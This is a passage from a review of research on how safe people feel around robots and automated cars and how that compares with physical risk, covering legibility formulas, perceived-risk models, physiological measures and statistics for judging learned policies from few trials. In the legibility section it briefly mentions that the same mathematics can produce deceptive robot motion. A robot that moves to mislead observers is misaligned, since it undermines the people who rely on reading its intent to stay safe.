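These formulas give a speed of 72.5 centimetres per second and a distance of 16 centimetres for the sponge, which has a score of 7.4. For the knife, which has a score of 70.8, they give 65.9 centimetres per second and 25 centimetres. The researchers used Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, to measure how consistently people ordered the danger categories. It was 0.31 for speed and 0.20 for distance, so individuals differed a good deal around these averages.

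The speeds people preferred for the sponge and the knife differ by about 9%. Oechsner and colleagues cite an estimate that people notice a change in a robot's speed only when it reaches 25 to 30%. A robot that slowed down by 9% whenever it picked up a knife might therefore not reassure anyone, though the extra 9 centimetres would be easier to see. The true difference in preferred speed could be larger, because legal limits capped the arm at 76 centimetres per second and people may have wanted the sponge to arrive faster than that.

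People have a physical reason to want a knife to arrive slowly and stop further away, since a collision with a blade is worse than one with a sponge. But the danger score reflects opinion, which can differ from the actual danger. A coffee cup scores 35 whether or not the coffee is scalding, and the arm always held the knife with its handle towards the person.

People also chose a slightly slower approach and a slightly larger gap for the empty gripper than for the harmless objects. Several said that the open gripper "looks a bit like it's going to choke you." An empty gripper can pinch, but it can't stab anyone or spill anything on them. The difference in speed and distance was not statistically significant, so the comments are better evidence that people were wary of the gripper.

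### Size and posture

In Haney and colleagues' warehouse study, raising a virtual robot's shelves from 0.5 to 1.5 metres had no effect on fear, surprise or trust. In two earlier experiments they cite, people felt less safe when a taller physical robot approached them. Haney and colleagues suggest that their participants felt less threatened because they were working with the robot, or because it was virtual. A tall robot can be more dangerous if its load might topple or if it blocks the view behind it, so the participants' lack of reaction doesn't necessarily mean they judged the danger accurately.

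Posture is easier to separate from physical risk, because a programmer can change it without changing the robot's limits. In *Safe Spot*, Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues (2024) gave Spot two walking styles, a "dominant" trot on straight legs with its arm raised and a "submissive" crawl on bent legs with its arm pulled in. Both styles had a top speed of 0.5 metres per second and were set to keep half a metre away from obstacles.

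Twenty-one people in Delft each met a robot 32 times, half the time head-on in a corridor 1.2 metres wide and half the time at a crossing. They rated its safety at 3.5 out of 5 when it was submissive and 3.2 when it was dominant. The type of encounter had an equally large effect, with ratings of 3.5 at the crossing and 3.2 in the corridor.

People reported feeling less safe with the dominant robot but walked past it in the same way. Motion trackers showed that the smallest distance between person and robot in the corridor was practically the same for both postures, and at the crossing people were no more likely to let the dominant robot go first. The narrow corridor left them little room to move differently, so their behaviour might have differed in a wider space.

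The simplest interpretation is that posture changed how safe people felt but left the risk about the same. One participant assumed that the low robot was more cautious and would detect them in time, but its settings didn't make it any better at detecting people. Posture may still affect the physical risk somewhat. Another participant worried about touching the tall robot when swinging their arms, and a raised arm is closer to people's faces.

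A low posture didn't reassure everyone. One person thought the crouching robot looked like an animal stalking prey and felt it might pounce. People who compare a four-legged robot to a dog may react to it as they would to the kind of dog they have in mind.

### Legibility and predictability

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, gave the standard mathematical account of legibility and predictability. They pointed out that the two depend on opposite inferences. Motion is predictable when an observer who knows the goal can infer the path, and legible when an observer who has seen only part of the path can infer the goal.

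Let *ξ* be the robot's path and *C*[*ξ*] its cost, meaning whatever the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of the path. The predictability score is

Predictability(*ξ*) = exp(−*C*[*ξ*])

so the cheapest path is the most predictable, and the score falls exponentially as the cost rises.

For legibility, suppose the robot has moved from its start *S* to a point *Q*. The observer compares the possible goals *G* using Bayes' rule:

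*P*(*G* | path from *S* to *Q*) ∝ *P*(path from *S* to *Q* | *G*) × *P*(*G*)

*P*(*G*) is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved. Dragan and Srinivasa calculate the other factor by dividing the sum over all routes to *G* that begin with the observed path by the sum over all routes from *S* to *G*. Each route counts in proportion to exp(−*C*), so an inefficient detour adds very little. A goal becomes more probable if the path so far is an efficient way to start towards it.

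*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) states the resulting score as

Legibility(*ξ*) = ∫₀ᵀ *P*(*G*\* | *ξ* up to time *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫₀ᵀ *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *G*\* is the true goal, *T* is the duration of the movement, and *f*(*t*) is a weight that is larger early in the movement. The score is a weighted average of the probability the observer assigns to the true goal.

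A robot arm reaching for one of two cups that stand side by side can move in a straight line or first bend away from the other cup. An observer watching the straight reach might assign the correct cup probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 at four successive moments. For the curved reach, the probabilities might be 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1. If legibility is the average of these probabilities, weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1, the straight reach scores 0.59 and the curved one 0.89. But the straight reach is more predictable because it is shorter, so a designer can't always maximise both legibility and predictability.

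Exaggerating a robot's motion makes its goal clearer only up to a point. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) reports experiments with novices in which legibility improved as long as the path stayed within a certain limit of unpredictability. Beyond this limit, people found the motion confusing and became less confident that they knew the robot's goal.

The evidence that legible motion also makes people feel safer is less direct. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) tested legible and predictable motion in a task people did with a physical robot, and reported better task performance and higher ratings for measures such as trust or comfort. Conversely, some of Hashimoto and colleagues' participants described growing uneasy when Spot stumbled, raised or lowered its head at the last moment, or stopped on some trials and kept walking on others.

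Legible motion should also reduce physical risk, because someone who knows where an arm is going can keep their hand out of the way. But it doesn't make a collision gentler, and a curved reach sweeps through more space than a straight one. Legible motion also conveys only the goal of the movement. A person can see that an arm is reaching for a bottle of bleach without knowing what the robot will mix with it. Dragan showed that the same mathematics can also generate deceptive motion, so a robot that seems easy to read may be misleading.

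Many of the robots in these experiments followed programmed paths or were controlled by a hidden operator, and they moved in much the same way in each trial. A robot running a learned policy may move differently when the lighting changes or a chair is in its way. People who expect such a robot to take one path could stop feeling safe when it takes another.

### Feeling and physical risk in the same experiment

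A few experiments compared people's feelings with a physical measure of the same movements. Kulic and Croft, in *Anxiety detection during human-robot interaction*, moved a robot arm along paths from two planners. One was a conventional potential-field planner, which treats the goal as attracting the arm and obstacles as repelling it. The other, the "safe" planner, minimised the force that a collision along the path could have. *Physiological and subjective responses to articulated robot motion* (2007) reports a trial with 36 people, who felt less anxiety and surprise with the safe planner, so their feelings agreed with the calculated hazard.

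*Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lasota and Shah, 2015) found the same kind of agreement when people and a robot worked side by side. One version of the robot took the shortest path, and the other adapted its motion to the person. With the adaptive version, the average separation was 15.1% greater, and people said they felt safer and more comfortable. People also finished the task 5.57% faster, and the robot spent 17.3% less time idle.

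Separation is only one part of physical risk, and the adaptive robot differed in more than distance. It also got in people's way less, which alone could have improved their ratings. Both experiments changed the whole path, so many cues became safer at once. Perceived safety and physical risk diverged more easily when researchers changed one thing at a time. Spot's posture affected the ratings but not the measured distances. On Haney and colleagues' straight aisle, a large increase in speed hardly affected the ratings.

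Fear can also create physical risk, because a startled person may jerk a hand into the robot's path. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments that counted such involuntary movements at different robot speeds and distances. The researchers used the counts to build a component that adjusts the robot's motion to keep the probability of a startle within a chosen range. Startle is in one way a better measure of perceived safety than a questionnaire, because the reaction is itself a hazard, but it would miss someone who is frightened and doesn't flinch.

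### A safety index with a personal parameter

In *Integrating Perceptions*, Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi tried to combine physical and perceived safety in a single formula. Their index runs from 0 (least safe) to 1 (most safe), and a computer can update it continuously using a depth camera.

The calculation starts with the distance *d* between robot and person and the speed *v* at which they are approaching each other. The stopping distance is *b* = *v*²/2*A*, where *A* is the robot's maximum deceleration. It counts as positive if the two are getting closer and negative if they are moving apart. The next step compares the remaining gap with two fixed distances:

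*x* = (*d* − *b* − *D*ₘᵢₙ) / (*D*ₘₐₓ − *D*ₘᵢₙ)

*D*ₘᵢₙ is the closest allowable distance, for example 0.46 metres, and *D*ₘₐₓ is a distance that counts as safe, for example 3.7 metres. Both examples come from research on how much space people keep between one another. The index is then

index = *x*^*ρ*

with any result below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits.

The personal parameter *ρ* adjusts the index to the individual. Since *x* lies between 0 and 1, a *ρ* below 1 raises the index and a *ρ* above 1 lowers it. Suppose a robot that can brake at 1 metre per second squared is 2 metres away and approaching at 0.75 metres per second. Then *b* is 0.28 metres and *x* is 0.39. The robot poses the same danger whatever the person's *ρ*, but the index is 0.76 for a *ρ* of 0.29, 0.39 for a *ρ* of 1, and 0.15 for a *ρ* of 2.

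To estimate *ρ*, the researchers simulated a medical evacuation with 61 people, mostly students, whose average age was 20. Thirty-one played casualties, whom the robot fetched and carried, and 30 were bystanders. The robot either drove itself, at 0.3 or 0.75 metres per second, or moved under remote control at 0.5, and each person experienced every mode twice. For each person, the researchers then chose the *ρ* that brought the index closest to that person's safety ratings.

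| Average | Bystanders | Casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Overall safety rating (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 4.23 |
| Safety rating for parts of the trial (1 to 5) | 4.29 | 3.85 |
| Fitted index (0 to 1) | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Fitted *ρ* | 0.97 | 0.29 |

The casualties rated the robot as less safe than the bystanders did, yet the casualties' *ρ* was much lower, which is supposed to indicate greater tolerance. Pandey and colleagues suggest that casualties were more comfortable because they expected the robot to come close, but the casualties' ratings don't support this. A better explanation is that *ρ* depends on how close the robot came. The robot drove right up to the casualties, so *x* was low, and only a small *ρ* could raise the index to match their still fairly good ratings. Working backwards from the averages gives an *x* of very roughly 0.57 for casualties and 0.94 for bystanders.

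When *x* is close to 1, almost any *ρ* gives an index close to 1. The bystanders' true *ρ* is therefore hard to estimate from their ratings, which may be why the estimates varied so much, with a maximum of 2.87. It isn't safe to assume that a *ρ* measured in one role applies to another.

The result on repeated exposure has a similar problem. Casualties' average rating rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5 between the first and second trial in each mode, yet the paper concludes from a drop in their average index, from 0.88 to 0.83, that they felt less safe. The researchers fitted one *ρ* to each person's trials, so any change in the index between trials must come from the recorded distances and speeds. The robot probably came somewhat closer or moved somewhat faster the second time, while the people it approached were getting used to it. Bystanders' ratings and index hardly changed.

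Pandey and colleagues also looked for types of people using a clustering algorithm, which groups similar values. It divided the casualties into four groups and one outlier, and the bystanders into five groups and one outlier. The two largest groups of casualties had 13 people, with an average index of 0.89, and 11 people, with an average of 0.98. If such types are real, a robot could identify a new user's type from a few reactions instead of learning each person's *ρ* from scratch.

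The evidence that people fall into types is weak, however. Several groups had only two to four members, and two neighbouring groups of bystanders averaged 0.86 and 0.89. This kind of algorithm can find groups in any small, uneven set of numbers. The researchers also grouped people by the index, which includes how the robot happened to move. They didn't check whether the same groups appear among new people.

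### Differences between people

Age, gender and experience had little effect in several of these studies. Haney and colleagues found that age, sex, work experience and experience with robots made no difference to any of their measures. Hamad and colleagues found that gender, age, profession and anxiety about technology did not significantly affect how often people startled, although people got used to the robot's motions quickly. In their quiz study, however, Akalin and colleagues found that women and people prone to anxiety gave lower safety ratings.

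These results may be compatible. Startling is a reflex, while the quiz players described how they felt with a robot that insulted and ignored them. In the virtual warehouse, nearly everyone's fear was at the minimum, which left little room for groups to differ. The participants were also mostly young, averaging about 25 in the warehouse and 28 in Delft, so these experiments are a poor test of how older people react.

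Experience had a clearer effect in Delft, though not in the direction the researchers expected. People who had encountered Spot in person before the experiment rated its safety at 3.3, while people who knew it only from photos and videos rated it at 3.5. The difference is small, and one group had 11 people and the other 10. Publicity videos might leave out the robot's stumbles, in which case the lower rating may be better informed.

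## Why passengers of automated cars feel at risk

Someone who feels uneasy beside a robot can usually step back, but a passenger in an automated car can't leave while it is moving. Driving researchers call the amount of danger a person feels at a given moment "perceived risk". Crash rates cover millions of miles, so they can't show whether a passenger had good reason to be alarmed at a particular moment. Researchers instead compare perceived risk with measures of how close the car was to a collision.

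### Time to collision and headway

Time to collision is the gap to the car in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Time headway is the gap divided by the following car's own speed. If *g* is the gap, *v* the speed of the following car and *u* the speed of the leading car, then

time to collision = *g* / (*v* − *u*)

time headway = *g* / *v*

Suppose an automated car is 10 metres behind another and both are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The gap isn't closing, so the time to collision is infinite, the best possible score, but the headway is a third of a second. If the leading car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the automated car takes one second to react, the gap shrinks to 6 metres in that second and the time to collision falls to 0.75 seconds. Even if the automated car then brakes equally hard, it will hit the leading car.

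When both cars can brake equally hard, the following car travels an extra distance equal to its speed *v* times its reaction time before it stops. It avoids a collision only if its headway is at least as long as its reaction time. A car that always started braking within 0.2 seconds would need a gap of 6 metres, so it would narrowly avoid a collision with a gap of 10. But the passenger's alarm is reasonable, because the passenger doesn't know how quickly the car reacts, and a person who had to take over would need far longer. Time to collision is misleading here because it assumes that both cars will keep their present speeds.

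Headway's weakness is that it ignores the speed of the leading car. A car travelling at 25 metres per second, 50 metres behind another, has a headway of 2 seconds whether the other car is moving at the same speed or standing still. The time to collision is infinite in the first case and 2 seconds in the second. Neither measure covers a car drifting in from the next lane.

When passengers' sense of safety disagrees with a metric, the metric may therefore be wrong. An analyst who recorded only time to collision would count the tailgating car as perfectly safe and its nervous passenger as undertrusting it. People do seem to care about headway when they drive. *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model* (Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink, 2020) cites studies in which drivers following another car at more than 10 metres per second kept a nearly constant headway whatever the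 speed.

### Risk fields

Kolekar and colleagues model perceived risk as the chance of something happening multiplied by how bad it would be. Their model divides the road ahead into a grid. Each point on the grid has a cost, which is high where there is another car, and a value for how strongly the driver believes their own car could end up there in the next few seconds. The perceived risk is

risk = Σ cost(*x*, *y*) × belief(*x*, *y*)

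On a straight road, the belief at a point *x* metres ahead and *y* metres to the side is

belief(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x* − *vt*)² × exp(−*y*² / 2*σ*²), where *σ* = *mx* + *c*

Here *v* is the car's speed and *t* is how many seconds the driver looks ahead, so the field ends at a distance of *vt*. The constants *p*, *m* and *c* set its height and width. In a bend, the field follows the car's predicted path and widens as the driver turns the wheel further.

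The field assigns a high risk to tailgating. With a look-ahead time of 1.2 seconds, the field's height 10 metres ahead of the tailgating car is about ten times as great when that car travels at 30 metres per second as at 15. But the formula doesn't include the speed of the car in front, so the result is the same whether the car in front is cruising or has just braked.

The researchers fitted the model to the driving of one 25-year-old volunteer in a simulator. They combined it with a simple controller that acts only when the risk passes a threshold, then compared the resulting driving with published studies of seven kinds of situation. Like human drivers, the model slowed down on narrow lanes and moved away from parked cars. But it failed to return fully to its lane after overtaking, and it would speed up at an intersection because there is more open road there.

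These comparisons are based on how people drive, which is only indirect evidence of how they feel. *DRIFT* (2026), a newer risk-field model, has the same limitation. It scored 89% on a measure of how often drivers in recorded traffic changed lanes towards areas of lower calculated risk, compared with 82% and 78% for two earlier models. But drivers also change lanes to reach an exit or pass a slow lorry.

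### The difficulty of avoiding a collision

He, Happee and Wang (2023), in *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles*, start from the idea that people feel at risk when a collision would be hard to avoid. Their model is called PCAD, for "potential collision avoidance difficulty". It takes in the positions, velocities and accelerations of two vehicles and puts out a number that the researchers rescale to run from 0 to 10:

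risk = *A* × *W*

*A* is the smallest change in velocity, by braking, steering or both, that would take the car off a collision course. If **v** is the car's present velocity and *S* is the set of velocities that would not lead to a collision, then

*A* = the minimum of ‖**s** − **v**‖ over all **s** in *S*

For example, a car travelling at 16.7 metres per second, 50 metres behind one travelling at 8.3, will reach it in 6 seconds. Braking to match speeds would take a change of about 8.3 metres per second. Moving sideways by the width of a car, say 2 metres, would take a sideways speed of only 0.33 metres per second. *A* is the smaller of the two, 0.33. At a gap of 10 metres, the car has 1.2 seconds left and *A* rises to about 1.7.

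*W* accounts for the severity of a crash. It is (*v*/*v*₀)^*α*, where *v*₀ is a reference speed such as the speed limit and *α* sets how quickly risk grows with speed.

When both cars travel at the same speed, *A* is zero, so the model would have the same blind spot as time to collision. To avoid this, the researchers replace each car's velocity with the velocity that a person might perceive:

perceived velocity = actual velocity + acceleration × time + imagined velocity

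The imagined velocity moves the two cars towards each other. It represents what might go wrong, such as the leading car braking suddenly or the person's own car drifting.

He, Happee and Wang compared PCAD with three other models on two sets of ratings from driving simulators. In the merging data, people supervised an automated car on a motorway while other cars pulled in ahead and braked. In the obstacle data, people driving at 25 metres per second rated stationary obstacles that suddenly appeared. The table gives adjusted *R*², roughly the share of the variation in events' average ratings that a model accounts for.

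| Model | What it takes in | Merging | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAD | Positions, velocities, accelerations and uncertainty about both cars | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Risk field | Position of the other car or obstacle, own speed | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Regression | Gap and the other car's braking | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Collision energy | Estimated probability and energy of a collision | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The regression comes from an earlier analysis of the merging data. In its original form, it is

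rating = 9.384 − 2.473 ln(smallest gap) − 0.038 (years with a licence) − 0.201 (other car's acceleration) + 0.470 (if the person is a woman)

Halving the smallest gap adds 1.7 points, and braking at 8 metres per second squared instead of 2 adds 1.2, since braking counts as negative acceleration. This short formula did as well as PCAD on merging cars, but it covers only vehicles directly ahead, so it missed most of the obstacles. PCAD also fit the data better than the risk field when the researchers tested each model with parameters from the other dataset. Its fit was 0.79 for merging and 0.90 for obstacles, compared with 0.00 and 0.42 for the risk field.

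The collision-energy model began as an estimate of actual risk. It fit the merging data well, which suggests that people's average ratings rose and fell with the physical danger, although the researchers had tuned the model to those ratings.

Removing the imagined velocity from PCAD cut its fit to the merging data from 0.90 to 0.58, so people seem to respond to what the other car might do as well as to what it is doing. This fits the tailgating example, where the danger lies entirely in what the leading car might do.

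The high fits are for average ratings. When predicting one person's rating, PCAD was typically off by about 2.3 points out of 10, so it is much better at ranking situations than at predicting how a particular passenger will feel.

### When raters disagree

In *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk*, Huang, Yang and Hu (2025) tried to remove some of the differences between individuals. They showed 20 licensed drivers 113 clips of real traffic (74 minutes in total) on three screens. While each clip played, the drivers rated the risk by holding down a key from 1 (no risk) to 5 (high risk).

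Their model counts another road user as a hazard only if it will enter a rectangular zone around the car within four seconds. The length of the zone depends on headway, so a tailgating car has a hazard in its zone even at a constant gap. The risk from each road user is then

risk = time factor × distance factor × attention × energy

The time factor is larger for hazards that will enter the zone sooner. Attention is greatest straight ahead and least to the side and behind, where a driver would have to turn to look. The energy term reflects how bad a collision would be. A neural network predicts the rating from these risks, the type of road and the car's own motion.

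The researchers first trained the network using only the moments on which most drivers agreed. The network then labelled the remaining moments, and the researchers retrained it after adding its most confident labels to the training data. This method is called semi-supervised learning because people supply only some of the labels.

The final accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 67.8% for ordinary training. However, the researchers measured the higher figure only on moments when drivers agreed and the lower one on the whole test set, so part of the 20-percentage-point improvement comes from an easier test. The agreed test set also had only six moments in the riskiest category, which the researchers expanded to 184 with synthetic examples.

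It is fairer to compare different inputs to the same network on the same test. With the inverse of time to collision as the input, the network identified 65% of the labels correctly, compared with 77% and 79% for two existing risk models and 88% for the new one. Time to collision again misses much of what people react to. The drivers' disagreements are also useful, because a car company needs to know which situations frighten only some of its passengers.

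### Inferring a risk curve from short clips

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, collected far more ratings. They recruited licensed drivers online and showed them simulated motorway drives from inside an automated car. The final data contain 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people. There were 105 events in four scenarios:

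- **Hard braking:** the car in front brakes hard.
- **Merging with hard braking:** a car joins the motorway in front of the automated car and then brakes.
- **Lane change:** a car moves in from the next lane, in some events hesitantly or without completing the move.
- **Joining traffic:** the automated car itself merges into a busy motorway.

Each person watched 16 events in six-second clips. After every clip, they rated its most dangerous moment from 0 to 10. The researchers dropped a person's ratings for an event if their correlation with the group average was below 0.3. This removed about 22% of the ratings from people who finished the study. Some of the dropped ratings probably came from people who were not paying attention, but others may have come from people who felt the danger at a different time from everyone else, so the remaining data probably overstate how similarly people judge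 danger.

A rating gives the highest point of perceived risk in a clip but not when it occurred or how long it lasted. To estimate a continuous curve, the researchers assumed that each manoeuvre produces a response that rises quickly and fades slowly:

*k*(*t*) ∝ *t*^(*a*−1) × e^(−*t*/*b*)

Here *t* is the time since the manoeuvre began, and *a* and *b* set the shape. The curve for one person and event is a baseline plus a weighted combination of these responses. The script fixes when each response starts. A computer then adjusts the baseline and weights until the curve's peak in each clip is close to the person's rating.

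The shapes came from a separate simulator study, in which 25 people supervised an automated car and squeezed a pressure sensor harder as they felt more at risk. To check their method, the researchers took nine events from this study that they hadn't used to set the shapes, kept only the start, the end and the highest value in each six-second segment, and tried to reconstruct the rest. The average error was 0.29 points out of 10. Rank correlation with the original curves averaged 0.72 and was statistically significant in eight of the nine events.

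This is good evidence that the method can rebuild a continuous rating from a few points, but weaker evidence that the curve follows what people felt. He, Happee and Wang had earlier decided not to use the timing of these simulator ratings, because people seemed to press the sensor in a fixed pattern regardless of the current risk. The check also covered only merging with hard braking, so the curves for the other three scenarios depend more on the assumed shapes.

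### Pupils and heart rate

In the simulator study, He and colleagues also recorded pupil size and heart rate, which don't depend on how people used the sensor. They shifted each signal by up to three seconds in either direction to find where it best matched the inferred risk curve. At the median across the nine events, pupils widened 0.4 seconds before perceived risk rose, and heart rate followed 2.5 seconds after it. They suggest that the body becomes alert first, the person then reports the risk, and the heart responds last.

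The individual events don't support this sequence well. Heart rate matched the curve significantly in only three events, where it was either simultaneous or 1.1 seconds early. The 2.5-second delay comes from events where the match could have been chance. Pupil responses matched the curve significantly in four events, with shifts ranging from 0.4 seconds early to 1.1 seconds late. The size of the largest pupil or heart response did not significantly predict the height of the risk peak, though nine events are too few to rule out a connection.

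Other driving studies offer somewhat more support for using pupil size to measure perceived risk. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) reviews one in which pupil size correlated with perceived risk during the riskier events. Heart rate rose in that study but had no measurable relation to how much risk people felt. In another, physiological signals picked up sudden events such as a close approach but missed discomfort that developed slowly and lasted. A car that monitored its passengers this way might therefore miss their discomfort during ten minutes of tailgating.

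Facial expressions were even less informative in van Elburg and colleagues' own simulator experiment. Software could analyse the faces of 24 people and detected no reaction to the critical event in 15 of them. Of the nine who reacted, eight looked happy at some point and four looked surprised, but fear was never the dominant expression.

### Brief peaks and lasting unease

A single rating after a ride can be the same for a short fright and for a long period of moderate worry. People who look back on an experience tend to give great weight to its most intense moments and little to its duration. He and colleagues used their curves to separate the two. For a clip of length *T*, the average perceived risk is

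*E* = (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *r*(*t*) d*t*

where *r*(*t*) is the inferred risk at time *t*. In one clip, the automated car followed another closely throughout, and the peak and the average were both 5.41. In a second clip, the leading car braked suddenly. The peak was nearly the same, at 5.11, but the average was only 2.78. A rating of the worst moment would hardly distinguish these clips, although the passenger in the first spent far longer feeling at risk.

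Clips with the same rating also differed in average risk between scenarios. Among clips rated about 4, the median was 3.30 when another car changed lanes and 1.97 when a car merged and braked. The researchers compare this with people's tendency to neglect duration. But they had told participants to rate the most dangerous moment, so the ratings would have left out duration even if people remembered it perfectly.

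They also measured how concentrated the risk was within each clip. They subtracted the lowest value from the curve and calculated

*F* = (mean of the curve)² / mean of the squared curve

The closer *F* is to 1, the more evenly the risk is spread over the clip. If the risk is high for a quarter of the clip and zero otherwise, *F* is 0.25. Without the clips that showed almost no change, the median *F* was about 0.63 for hard braking and for lane changes, 0.49 for merging with hard braking and 0.44 for joining traffic, so the peaks were briefer in the two merging scenarios.

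Peaks in perceived risk and lasting unease need different design remedies. Braking earlier and more gently may lower a peak, while lasting unease behind another car calls for a longer headway. A developer who minimised only the highest rating could leave passengers mildly worried for the whole journey. However, all these averages depend on the assumed response shapes, so the tailgating clip, where the risk stayed constant, is a more reliable example than small differences between scenarios.

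### Cues as risk rises and falls

Ratings depended much more on the size of the gap than on how hard a car braked. The table gives each factor's partial *η*², the share of the variation in ratings that the factor explains after excluding variation explained by the other factors.

| Scenario | Starting gap | Cruising speed | Strength of braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 32% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
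| Merging with hard braking | 17% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Joining traffic | 14% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

People watching a video can't feel their own car slow down, so braking probably matters more on a real road.

To find out which cues matter at which moment, He and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the risk curve from the vehicles' motion. Its average error on events outside its training data was 0.51 points, compared with 1.62 for PCAD and 2.12 for the risk field. The network has about a million adjustable parameters, while PCAD has seven and the risk field has four, so the network can fit much more complicated patterns but is harder to interpret.

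They then used Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among its inputs. They sorted the inputs into conflict cues, such as closing speed, acceleration and the braking needed to avoid a crash, and stability cues, such as the gap and each vehicle's speed.

When risk was rising, conflict cues made up 58% of the total at medium risk and 59% at high risk, compared with 43% and 40% when risk was steady. The share of stability cues was typically about 10 percentage points higher when risk was falling than when it was rising at the same level of risk. For example, a passenger may become alarmed because the car ahead is suddenly getting closer, and relax once there is a comfortable gap again.

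The Shapley values describe the network, though, and people's minds may work differently. Part of the shift could also come from the traffic itself. Once the gap stops closing, the braking needed to avoid a crash is zero by definition, so the conflict cues give the network less to learn from.

### Calm and assertive driving

In the lane-change scenario, the automated car responded in a cautious, mild or aggressive style. This style had a statistically significant effect on ratings but accounted for only 0.7% of the variation by the same measure, compared with 5% for the distance at which the other car changed lanes.

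Driving style mattered more when people could feel the car move. Van Elburg and colleagues put 32 people in a moving simulator that reproduced drives recorded on a test track. The car went round a right-hand bend and stopped at a stop sign, in either a calm or a more dynamic style. Time to collision fell faster and reached a lower value in the dynamic style. Throughout each drive, people rated their comfort by turning a knob from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable). Their comfort fell while the car cornered and braked, especially in the dynamic style, and recovered as it drove on.

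Runs in which a pedestrian crossed the road at the stop sign help show whether comfort dropped only because people dislike being thrown about. Apart from the time the car spent waiting, it moved the same way with and without the pedestrian, so the forces on people's bodies could not explain any difference in comfort between the two. The pedestrian made no difference when the car drove in the calm style, but doubled the drop in comfort when it drove in the dynamic style.

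People therefore seem to have reacted to what would happen if the car failed to stop. This is reasonable, because risk depends on the severity of harm as well as its probability, and time to collision does not measure severity. The effect may be smaller in ordinary traffic, because the first pedestrian was meant to surprise people, and before the last four runs the experimenters falsely told them that the car might hit a pedestrian.

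## Judging a learned policy from a few runs

A passenger alarmed by a hard stop is reacting to one moment, but deciding whether to take the same car every day, or to leave a robot alone in the kitchen, requires predicting future runs. People can't read a learned policy to find out what it will do, so they usually judge it by the few runs they have watched or read about.

### What twenty clean runs can show

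Suppose a robot completes 20 runs without a failure. If every run has the same probability *p* of failing, and one run doesn't affect the next, the probability of 20 clean runs is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Statisticians often take the highest plausible failure rate to be the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

After 20 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a robot's failure rate is about 14%. The true rate may be much lower, but these runs can't rule out a policy that fails one time in eight.

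There is a shortcut for any number *n* of clean runs. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a policy completes n independent runs without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate at about 3/n. The bound is 15% after 20 clean runs, 3% after 100 and 0.1% after 3,000. This is also why it takes so many miles to prove that a self-driving car is safe.

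A bad policy can also pass a short test by luck. A policy that fails 5% of the time would fail about every other day in a home where it did ten jobs a day, yet it has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of completing 20 test runs without a failure. A tester would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once.

Robotics researchers often test each task only five or ten times. If a robot succeeds in four runs out of five, its measured success rate is 80%, but the true rate *s* could be very different. The lower end of the usual exact 95% interval is the value of *s* at which four or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

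5*s*⁴(1 − *s*) + *s*⁵ = 0.025, so *s* = 0.28

The upper end is the value at which four or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − *s*⁵ = 0.025, so *s* = 0.995

The interval therefore runs from 28% to 99.5%. This method tends to give wide intervals, but the Wilson interval, a common alternative, still runs from 38% to 96%. The table shows exact intervals for some other results.

| Successes | Measured rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
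|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 0.5% to 72% |
| 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 35% to 93% |
| 9 of 12 | 75% | 43% to 95% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 28% to 99.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |

Even if a robot succeeds in 4 of 5 runs on one task and 1 of 5 on another, this is weak evidence that it is better at the first. Five successes distributed at random among the ten runs would be split at least this unevenly between the tasks 21% of the time.

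### Success rates and descriptions of failures

All the results in the table come from real robot evaluations used in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*. In that study, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed the evaluations to people without training in robotics. They used 16 kitchen tasks, such as closing an oven door, and seven had a result of 4 out of 5. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who either didn't finish or repeatedly failed checks of whether they had read the information.

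For each task, people saw a picture of the robot before it started, with up to four kinds of information:

- the robot's estimate of its success rate on this task
- the robot's estimate of how it would most likely fail
- its actual success rate on a similar task
- a description of an actual failure on a similar task

Each person saw all 16 combinations, including no information, paired at random with the tasks. The researchers presented test results as estimates, so the estimates were probably better than a robot's own guesses would be. People rated their confidence and comfort, then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing. The researchers picked the outcome at random, with the probability of success set to the robot's measured success rate.

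High success rates made people more comfortable having the robot do the task in their home and more willing to trust it to work alone. The success rate accounted for about 26% of the variation in these comfort and trust ratings. Descriptions of failures did not raise comfort, but there is no reason they should. It is useful to know that a robot may drop a pan lid, even if knowing this doesn't make someone feel better about the robot.

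All four kinds of information made people feel better able to assess the robot, but only the estimated success rate significantly improved their predictions. With it, they were right 61.9% of the time. They would have been right about 66% of the time if they had always predicted success, because the average success rate was 66%, and about 76% of the time if they had predicted success only when the rate was above half.

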